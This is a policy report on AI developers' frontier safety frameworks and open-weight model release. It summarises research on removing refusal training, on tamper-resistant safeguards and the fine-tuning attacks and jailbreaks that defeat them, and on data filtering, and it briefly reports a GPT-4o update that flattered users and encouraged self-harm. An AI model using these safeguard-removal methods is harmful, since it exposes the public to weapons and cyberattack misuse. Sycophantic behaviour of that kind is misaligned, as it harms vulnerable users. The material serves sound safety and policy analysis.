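# Open-weight release and the late or missing safety frameworks of AI developers

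## What is a frontier safety framework, and what does releasing weights mean?

A frontier safety framework is a public policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous abilities it tests its most capable models for, and what it will do if a model has them. The models are general-purpose systems like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the dangers are severe, such as help with making biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Over the same years, some developers, most prominently in China, France and the United States, released models that anyone can download, run and modify. Several of these developers published a framework late or not at all.

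### How a framework works

Most frameworks rest on conditional promises. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the formula: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are.

Suppose a company develops a model that writes software. Its framework sets a capability threshold, which the model crosses if it can break into a power station's control system without expert help. Before each release, the company's testers build a replica of such a system and see how far the model gets. If the model gets in, the company must have a safeguard running, such as a monitor that reads every request and cuts off accounts that seem to be preparing an attack. If people hired to test the monitor can still get past it, the company delays the release until they can't.

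People who disagree about the danger can still agree to this kind of promise. Someone who expects such a model next year can expect safeguards next year, while someone who expects it much later, or never, can expect to pay for little beyond the tests. The Carnegie Endowment paper treats this as one of the approach's main attractions.

The tests are hard to get right. The ideal experiment for a weapons threshold would give novices the model, some money and some months, and see whether they could build the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes, most often sets of questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions would presumably fail the real task too. But a model that does badly in testing may do well later if someone prompts it differently, trains it further or connects it to better tools. Some developers therefore add safeguards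 when a model comes near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "threshold" in this field. (The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.) An "enabling capability threshold" is the level of ability at which a model could make extreme harm possible if the developer deployed it without additional safeguards. The break-in test above checks for this kind of threshold. An "acceptable development or deployment threshold" applies once a model has reached the first threshold. It is a limit on residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and the developer may deploy the model or train it further only if that risk stays under the limit.

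A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, while a deployment threshold also depends on how well the safeguards hold and how users will get access to the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta assigns a model to a risk level taking into account whether it plans a closed, limited or open-weight release. The invented company could likewise conclude that its model is acceptable behind the monitor but unacceptable as a download, even though the model and its score on the break-in test are the same in both cases.

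Safety frameworks differ in what they cover. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that works on testing AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. All twelve cover safeguards on deployment, but only nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. The frameworks from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia have no capability thresholds in METR's sense, so a count of published frameworks overstates the number of companies that have set them.

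Anthropic, the first company to make the promise to halt, has since weakened it. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had required it to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outran its safety controls. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026, and Firstpost reported that the company had removed that requirement, citing heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation.

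### The Seoul commitments

At first, each company chose for itself whether to publish a framework. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments in Seoul, sixteen companies jointly promised to publish one by agreeing to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists nine American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI), Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai (now Z.AI) of China. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies appeared on the list on 7 February 2025: Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai.

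DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers of downloadable models, are not among the twenty, so if either has no framework, it has not broken a promise made in Seoul.

The signatories agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The four late signatories joined three days before that deadline. According to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and describe the safeguards that would keep its models below them. It was also to set out a procedure for models that reach a threshold, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could bring the risk below the threshold.

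The commitments give companies discretion in several ways. A company may define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place or the context of deployment, so both of the Forum's kinds of threshold qualify. It may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The commitments apply only to "frontier" models, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A developer some months behind the leaders could argue that it had no such model, though by signing it had still promised a safety framework.

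The Seoul text does not directly address open-weight release. It mentions weights twice, both times as something to secure. Companies will protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights against intruders and insiders, and will put robust security controls around unreleased ones. No clause restricts the release of weights or exempts companies that release them. The phrase about deployment contexts comes closest to the subject. Some signatories were already thinking about open release, though. In the UK government press release, Nick Clegg of Meta pointed to the company's recent release of Llama 3, and Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute said her organisation was committed to open-sourcing its language models. Both organisations had just signed up to the same duties as companies that kept their weights private.

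The commitments are voluntary by their own wording and attach no penalty to a missed deadline. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but added in the same press release that regulation would have to accompany them. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department about mandatory rules for its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that some signatories missed the date.

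Since then, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has asked its signatories for measurable risk tiers. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May 2026 explaining how its practices align with both. A developer that publishes a framework in late 2026 may therefore be responding more to a legal duty, or the expectation of one, than to the Seoul commitments.

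### From hosted access to downloadable weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers, and for a leading model it costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with the finished weights and suitable computers can run the model without repeating that training, and can change its behaviour by training it a little further, which is called fine-tuning.

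Developers can let people use a model without giving them its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment to which over a hundred experts contributed, has a table of release options that starts with models no outsider can use, such as Google's Flamingo. Next comes hosted access, where the weights stay private and users send requests through an app, a website, or a programming interface (API) that connects the model to their own software. Some developers also let API customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. Then come open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A few projects also release the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use.

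In a staged release, a developer moves through these channels in order and can stop at any stage before the last. It might give a model first to vetted testers, then to hosted users, and let everyone download it only if neither group finds anything alarming.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a proprietary model at any later date but cannot close an open-weight one. Z.AI, itself an open-weight developer, wrote the document jointly with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI. An open-weight release cannot be reversed because weights are files that can be copied perfectly. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which will deter casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. The host of a closed model can also correct it for all users at once, whereas an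 open-weight developer can only publish a new version and hope that people switch.

A licence does little to restore control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

Companies often call such models "open source", as Clegg did with Llama 3, but open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that places few conditions on use, change and redistribution. Most open-weight developers withhold their training data and training code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot reproduce it from scratch. Meta's Llama licences also impose restrictions that open-source licences usually lack. The missing data and code matter less for the risks that frameworks address than for scientific transparency, because someone who wants to misuse a model needs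 its weights but not its training data.

### Marginal risk

Developers also have to choose a baseline for measuring a model's danger. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already pose. If an attacker could get the same help from a textbook, a search engine or last year's downloadable model, a new model's marginal risk is close to zero, even if that help is dangerous.

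The result depends on the baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft compares a new model with the tools and information available at the time, including open-weight models. This baseline shifts as each company's release becomes part of what the next company measures against. Other companies use a fixed date. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as METR quotes it, concerns how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, so later releases by competitors don't change the baseline. People disagree about which baseline is right for open-weight models.

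Open release might plausibly discourage a company from making such commitments. Because the company cannot recall a released model or add a monitor to it later, it may hesitate to announce in advance the level of ability at which it would have to stop releasing weights. But open-weight developers also differ from other developers in size, home country, distance from the leading models and whether they signed commitments in Seoul, and any of these differences could delay a framework on its own. Releasing weights may therefore make a developer less willing to publish thresholds, or it may merely be common among firms that are slow to publish them for other reasons.

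## Which safeguards stop working once the weights are public?

Most safeguards in frontier safety frameworks work only while the developer runs the model. A company that sells hosted access can filter what passes between the user and the model, log requests and close accounts. None of these measures works on someone who downloads the weights and runs them on their own machine, because they send nothing to the company's servers. The downloaded model still has whatever behavior the developer trained into it before release, such as refusing dangerous requests.

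A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the controls it would have if it only hosted the model (Casper, O'Brien et al., *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

| Safeguard | With hosted access | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | Anyone who runs their own copy can leave the filters out |
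| Usage monitoring | The developer looks for patterns of misuse | The developer sees nothing that happens on other people's machines |
| Identity checks | Only vetted customers get sensitive functions | A copy runs for whoever has it |
| Account bans | The developer cuts off an abusive user | There is no account to close |
| Rate limits | The developer caps the number of requests | Only the user's hardware sets a limit |
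| Rollback and patching | One change reaches every user | Users can keep the old version |
| Protection of the weights from theft | Security keeps the model behind the other safeguards | Nothing remains to steal, though security matters until release |
| Refusal training | The model declines dangerous requests | It stays in the weights, but users can undo it cheaply |
| Removal of dangerous material from training data | The model lacks the knowledge | The gap in knowledge persists through much more retraining, but users can supply what is missing |

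The developer's hosted version keeps its filters, and a cloud company that serves the model can add its own. These filters cover many people, because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware to run. But they do little against a determined attacker. Tse and colleagues point out that one well-equipped team can strip a model's safeguards and repost it for everyone else.

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer roll it back for every user. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. That August, it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and by the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading it more than three million times a month. If someone had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b,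 OpenAI could not have rolled back the copies people had already downloaded.

Many frameworks require tighter security against theft of the weights as a model becomes more dangerous, because a thief could run the model without the developer's filters. Publishing the weights lets anyone do the same. A developer that promises strong security above some capability threshold therefore can't easily justify an open release above that threshold.

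### Refusal training

In refusal training, a developer gives a model examples of dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much dangerous capability remains. It tested Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

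The researchers measured each model's knowledge and compliance. They tested knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are harmless in themselves but cover expertise a weapon-maker would need. To test compliance, they wrote about 1,100 openly dangerous requests and counted how many the model answered. They multiplied the two results to estimate the model's "effective dangerous capabilities", then removed its refusal training and measured again. The safety gap is the difference between the two estimates.

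Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. Removing refusal training raised compliance to as much as 95% and barely changed scores on the knowledge questions. The combined score, accuracy multiplied by compliance, rose more in larger models because they answered more questions correctly. The smallest Llama model answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly and the largest about 85%. If both complied with 5% of dangerous requests before removal and 95% after, the small model's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 and the large one's from 0.04 to 0.81. Anyone who tested only the original versions would think the two were about equally safe.

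Yet developers usually test only the original version. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta or Alibaba had tested their models with the safeguards removed, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for its R1 model. An exception came a month later with OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, for which the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible.

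The toolkit gives only a rough estimate of danger. A model that does well on harmless questions may do worse on dangerous ones, so multiplying the two scores may overstate the threat. The researchers also studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to survive retraining.

More recent evidence suggests that removing safeguards is still cheap. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises an analysis that Anthropic published in September 2026 of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI. Vonk puts the cost of removing the model's safeguards at about $1,200. In a test of building complete attacks on a known flaw in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for public release. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and sells hosted access, so it has an interest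 in the comparison, but the figures are consistent with what Dombrowski and colleagues found on older models.

### Training that resists tampering

A developer might try to make its safeguards harder to remove than ordinary refusal training. Researchers measure this tamper resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands, where each step adjusts the weights once on a small batch of examples. Ordinary refusal training withstands a handful of steps.

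Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to do better by including the attacker in the training. They began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used an existing kind of method to suppress its weapons-related knowledge. Then, over 750 rounds, they simulated short fine-tuning attacks on the model, checked how far each attack had brought the knowledge back, and adjusted the original weights so that later attacks would recover less. In simplified form, they looked for weights θ that minimise

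a · L₁(attack(θ)) + b · L₂(θ)

where L₁ is low if an attacked copy of the model remains ignorant of the unwanted subject, L₂ is low if the model keeps its other abilities, and a and b set how much each goal counts. They called the method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested a model protected by its TAR method against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Before any safeguard, the model had answered 70.5% of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. After the attacks, models with four other safeguards recovered to between 61% and 66% on average, but the TAR model reached only 35%. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals than at keeping knowledge suppressed. After tampering, attempts to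 get harmful answers succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

The result on knowledge did not hold up well. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, with random variation between runs. The best run of each attack raised biosecurity accuracy above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model. The figures Tamirisa and colleagues reported fell within the range of the new runs, so the original measurements were sound. But the best run is more informative than a typical one, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

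Qi and colleagues also found that the knowledge was still in the model. An early version of TAR scored 25% in the standard test and over 45% when they changed only the format of the questions. Further training on material unrelated to weapons largely restored the "unlearned" knowledge. A small amount of harmless training also brought back much of the harmful behaviour in models protected with RepNoise, a second method designed to resist tampering.

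They advised making narrower claims, as the makers of burglar-resistant safes do. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. An AI developer could likewise state which kinds of tampering its safeguard withstands, and for how long. The developer would then have a definite basis for estimating residual risk in its safety framework.

Safeguards added after the main training have improved little since. Casper and colleagues found in March 2026 that the best of them withstand only several hundred steps of retraining in independent tests, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure for August. Some of these defences fail without any retraining. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that well-known jailbreaks raised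 the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case.

Defences are hard to compare partly because each team chooses its own attacks to test against. *TamperBench* (2026) combines attacks and evaluations in one toolkit so that researchers can compare defences on equal terms. Developers have begun to use safeguards for open-weight models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists their real-world effectiveness as a major gap in the evidence.

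### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also keep the model from learning the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without biology relevant to weapons. Their first filter searched each document for listed terms, such as "pathogen". A small language model could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this second check and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training run. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

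The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing biology, using 10,000 fine-tuning steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those added safeguards but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the missing biology. This is good evidence that the filtered models really lacked the knowledge, because Qi and colleagues had used much the same check to show that TAR had not removed it.

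Filtering may also work better as models grow, whereas the gap behind refusal training widens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered models performed on medicine as if they had been trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, and the effect was weaker in smaller models.

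The main weakness of filtering training data is that users can supply the missing knowledge when they run the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave each one to the filtered models with a scientific abstract containing the answer. The models did well on this test, but failed it when another safeguard disrupted their internal processing of the unwanted subject. No combination of defences worked against retraining and supplied text together.

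How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could find it without the model, so the model's help may be small. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts search their own field better than novices do, and a model that knows the field may likewise make better use of what it finds. They knew of no test of this in large models.

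Filtering seems to work for bodies of precise fact, such as virology, but not for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. Hackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two. This is a problem for open-weight developers because GLM-5.3 came so close to a withheld model in cyberattack. Filtering also has to be done well, and Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at it for gpt-oss was ineffective.

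Even the best result in *Deep Ignorance* is a modest delay. The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and someone equipped to run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training material may be the real obstacle for attackers, since the makers of WMDP spent over $200,000 on their harmless datasets and tests. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, is less hopeful. It argues that attackers can increasingly get AI help with the engineering, so tamper resistance only makes attacks more expensive. The experiment also used small models that were weak for their size and tested them mainly with multiple-choice questions, so its 10,000-step result doesn't guarantee that a frontier model would resist as long.

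### Hosted safeguards fail too

Safeguards on hosted models can fail too, and a fair comparison with these results has to account for that. Users get past them with jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to answer what it would normally refuse. Özcan and colleagues observe that even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks.

Researchers have also used fine-tuning services for hosted models to undo refusal training. The developer can inspect the data that customers upload, but Qi and colleagues note that this monitoring can be difficult.

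A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without filters or bans, just as someone who downloads an open-weight model can. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) argues for testing models that have fine-tuning services or whose weights may leak, as well as those that anyone can download. Filtered training data would still protect a developer whose hosted model was stolen, so research on open-weight safeguards is also useful to companies that never intend to publish weights.

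A developer that hosts its model can notice an attack and respond to it. If a jailbreak spreads, the company may see it in the requests, close the accounts involved and change the filter for everyone. This depends on monitoring, and misuse that nobody notices can continue on a hosted model too. The company also loses this ability if the weights are stolen, because it can't patch the thief's copy, but it still controls the model after a jailbreak or abuse of its fine-tuning service. An open-weight developer may learn of a flaw just as quickly, perhaps sooner because many outsiders can examine the weights, but it can repair only the versions that people choose to download next.

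### What a developer can still enforce

Releasing the weights therefore makes only part of a safety framework unenforceable. Before release, the developer controls the model as fully as a company that hosts its own. It can filter the training data, test the model with its safeguards removed, and refuse to publish the weights if the model crosses a capability threshold. Promises to do these things are just as binding on an open-weight developer, and outsiders can check some of them more easily because anyone with the weights can repeat the tests. Once people have copies, the developer cannot keep a promise to monitor users, exclude some of them or withdraw the model.

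Staged release lets a developer use both kinds of measure for a while. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes weights itself, sets out such a policy in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) and combines it with research on whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general ones. During the hosted stages, filters and bans work normally and the developer can watch what people try to do. Casper and colleagues note that a developer offering a fine-tuning service as a stage will usually want to leave customers' training data unrestricted, to see the misuse it should expect after full release. What the developer learns can change its decision to publish, but the filters and bans will not protect downloaded copies.

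Open-weight release brings a framework's capability and deployment thresholds close together, because few safeguards still work afterward. The developer can count only the safeguards inside the weights and, on the evidence, it has little reason to count refusal training. Data filtering is more durable, but it works by keeping the model from gaining the ability. So unless the same help is already available elsewhere, an open-weight model that crosses the capability threshold has very probably crossed the deployment threshold too. The developer's main remaining safeguard is then to keep the weights private.

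## Does publishing thresholds cost an open-weight developer more?

If a test result requires a developer to withhold a model's weights under its framework, the developer loses whatever it hoped to gain by releasing them. A company that sells hosted access can often respond to the same result by adding a safeguard and continuing to sell access. If withholding weights is usually a bigger loss than adding a safeguard, open-weight developers have an additional reason to avoid publishing thresholds. The size of the loss depends on why the developer wanted to release the weights.

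### Why companies give away their weights

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case for open release in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. He also wanted to avoid building Meta's products on a competitor's closed system, because Apple's rules had constrained its phone apps. AI Frontiers' guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) quotes Meta's earlier description of open-source AI as a way to "control our own destiny". In July 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Zuckerberg had become more guarded.

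Economists would call Llama a complement to Meta's apps, because a company can earn more from products that use good models as those models become cheaper. Chip makers are in a similar position. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Shepard (2026) made the same connection when Nvidia and Microsoft led an industry letter in favour of open weights in July 2026.

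Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by early August, argues that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models, keep the market competitive, free customers from dependence on one provider and strengthen American leadership. Many signatories sell hardware, cloud computing or software that runs on other developers' models, so they would also profit from what the letter recommends.

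At a summit in Dubai in early 2026, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that Qwen was open source and that the company made money from people training and running their models on its cloud, according to Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026). He contrasted "full-stack" companies such as Alibaba and Google, which can earn from cloud services and applications, with "pure-play" developers, which have little besides a model they give away and struggle to make money from it directly.

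DeepSeek is closer to a pure-play developer, but it sells hosted access. Anyone may run its models for free, but some businesses would rather pay DeepSeek to do it. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an August 2026 analysis of leaked minutes of an investor meeting, infers that the company's corporate revenue must come from its API, because DeepSeek earns nothing from its licence when customers run the models themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the investors that open source and making money are compatible, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

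Mistral's customers, by contrast, often want to run its models on their own machines so that sensitive data stays in-house, and the company helps businesses and governments do this. TIME (2026) put its annualised revenue at $400 million in early 2026, roughly twenty times the figure a year earlier. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Fortune (2025) that Mistral shares its weights and many of its findings but keeps some trade secrets for its work with customers.

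Other gains are harder to value in money. In the formal model of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), openness lowers another company's cost of adapting an AI model, separately from any licence fee. Cheaper adaptation attracts users, and by February 2026 Alibaba counted over a billion downloads of Qwen and more than 200,000 models derived from it. Fortune (2026) reports that such figures have become one measure of influence in the AI race between the United States and China.

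Openness can also help a firm's standing with researchers. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) quotes an earlier interview in which Liang said that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing its code and papers, and that technical people enjoy being followed. He expected any lead gained through secrecy to be short-lived. Governments may reward openness too. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) concludes that the Chinese government's support contributed substantially to the success of the country's open-weight models, though it may not last. According to the brief, it is also unclear whether the developers' commercial strategies will work in the long run.

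### What a firm gains and risks by publishing a framework

Meta said it released its framework in February 2025 to keep the promise it made by signing the Seoul commitments. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* adds that publishing is meant to show outsiders how the company makes release decisions and to advance research on evaluating models. Meta also used the announcement to argue for open release, which it called essential to American leadership, and stressed that its framework weighs a model's benefits as well as its risks. A company can thus use its framework to argue for the way it already does business.

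DeepSeek and Alibaba made no promise at Seoul, so they had less to gain from publishing a framework. Publishing one might reassure any developer's cautious customers, and it also meets an obligation for developers that fall under California's law or have signed the European code.

A safety framework gives critics a standard to hold the firm to. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its requirement to pause training, and the change made the news. A company that had never promised to pause could have kept training without attracting that attention.

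Open-weight developers may also worry about liability. AI Frontiers describes efforts in California, New York and other American states to codify or extend developers' liability when third parties misuse or modify their models. If a firm's safety framework names biological weapons as a possible danger of a model it can't recall, a plaintiff could cite the framework to show that the firm foresaw the harm. No company has given this as its reason for not publishing, so it is only a plausible motive. A firm that had tested carefully might also use its framework in its defence.

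The largest risk is that the firm will have to keep its promises while its competitors do as they please. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) observes that competition and geopolitics discourage any single developer from holding back a model.

### A worked example

The calculation below is this report's own illustration. Its numbers are invented and describe no real company.

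Let B be everything a firm gains by publishing a framework. For a firm that offers only hosted access, let p be the chance that its model crosses a capability threshold, and s the cost of the safeguards it must then add, including any delay. The promise costs the firm p × s on average, so it publishes if

B > p × s

A firm whose only release channel is downloadable weights has few safeguards to add. If its model crosses the threshold, the firm must withhold it and lose V, the value of open release. Writing q for its chance of crossing, it publishes if

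B > q × V

For two firms with equally capable models, q should be at least as high as p. The hosted firm can test its model much as customers will use it, whereas the open-weight firm must allow for other people retraining its model and connecting it to better tools for years after release. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that open-weight models potentially carry more risk than closed ones, but that testing should settle whether they do. He wanted the same mandatory tests for sufficiently capable models of both kinds. If those tests showed that later modification added little risk, q would be close to p.

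Inconclusive tests also hurt the open-weight firm more. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its newest public model, Claude Opus 4.6, might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A hosted firm with such doubts can release the model with added safeguards, but an equally cautious open-weight firm would have to withhold it, even though it might be harmless.

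Now suppose that publishing is worth 10 to each firm.

| Release channel | Chance of crossing the threshold | Loss if the model crosses it | Expected cost | Does the firm publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | Yes |
| Downloadable weights only | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | No |
| Downloadable weights, with hosted access as a fallback | 0.5 | 60 − 45 = 15 | 7.5 | Yes |

The firm in the last row would like to release its weights but can sell hosted access if it has to keep them private. Hosted access is worth 45 after the firm pays for filters and monitoring, so crossing a threshold costs it 15 instead of 60. With these numbers, the firm will publish its thresholds if its fallback is worth more than 40.

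Most of the gap in expected loss between the hosted firm and the open-weight firm without a fallback comes from how much each would lose by crossing a threshold. If the open-weight firm had the hosted firm's 0.3 chance of crossing, its expected loss would still be 18. If it kept its 0.5 chance but lost only 20, its expected loss would be 10, and it would have no reason to prefer silence. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether losing open release is worse for a developer than adding safeguards.

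Publishing thresholds won't cost every open-weight developer more than a hosted one. Safeguards on a hosted model take staff and time and sometimes block legitimate customers, and a hosted firm may conclude that no safeguard is good enough. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, it lost the revenue from a general release. Meta might have lost little money directly by withholding a Llama model, since it did not depend on selling access to Llama. Mistral might lose more, because many of its customers pay for models they can run themselves, but it could still license the weights privately to vetted customers. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which a developer widens access as it demonstrates safety. Any workable tier between full release and none would reduce the loss.

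The calculation also holds only if the framework changes what the firm does. A company that would have withheld a dangerous model anyway loses nothing extra by promising to, and the same is true of a hosted firm that promises to buy better filters when it already planned to.

A limited search found no author who compares open-weight and closed developers in this way. A commentary in AI Frontiers comes closest. It argues that closed developers can comply more easily with export controls, licensing and liability rules because they control the use and custody of their models, and that emerging norms about acceptable risk come mainly from closed developers' practice. These claims concern regulation more than voluntary frameworks. The commentary also calls it "relatively straightforward" to require outside testing before release and a documented release decision. On that view, an open-weight developer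 can test its models and explain its release decisions without much difficulty, but a duty to withhold a model would be harder to meet.

### Four predictions

If the calculation is roughly right, firms that release only weights should publish later than firms that host their models. The benefit of publishing has probably grown since 2023, as companies made commitments in Seoul and governments passed laws. As that benefit rises from zero, it reaches 6, the level at which the hosting firm publishes, well before it reaches 30, the level at which the weights-only firm does. The firms compared must be otherwise similar, because a hosting company with a large safety team and a Seoul commitment would probably publish early whatever it did with its weights.

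Open-weight firms are also likely to tie their thresholds to models that are already available. Each firm can lower q through how it words its own thresholds. If its framework calls for withholding a model only when that model would help attackers more than anything they can already download, a firm that rarely leads the field will rarely have to withhold one. If q fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the open-only firm's expected cost would drop from 30 to 6, and it would publish its thresholds.

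A threshold set relative to existing models can be justified because it measures marginal risk. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved releasing gpt-oss partly because it was behind the leading closed models, and DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 grades new models against existing ones. But Microsoft also compares its models with what is already available, so a relative threshold is weak evidence about a firm's motive.

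A third prediction is that open-weight firms publish thresholds once they have a hosted service to fall back on. DeepSeek seems to have one. According to an unofficial translation of the investor meeting, which The Low Down published and Liang has not confirmed, he said that in the worst case selling API access could support a listed company. His worst case was a halt in technical progress, but API customers could also pay for a model whose weights were kept private because it was too dangerous to release.

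The timing fits less well. ChinaTalk cites an analysis from February 2025 in which DeepSeek put its theoretical income at $562,027 a day, assuming it charged R1's API prices for all use of its V3 and R1 models. Actual income was much lower, because V3 cost less and the app and website were free. Even so, DeepSeek was already selling hosted access almost two years before its policy of December 2026. A defender of the calculation could reply that hosted income was still too small a fallback compared with the value of open release. But outsiders can't see either value, so the same reply could be made about almost any delay. The prediction would be more convincing if several firms published soon after their hosted income grew.

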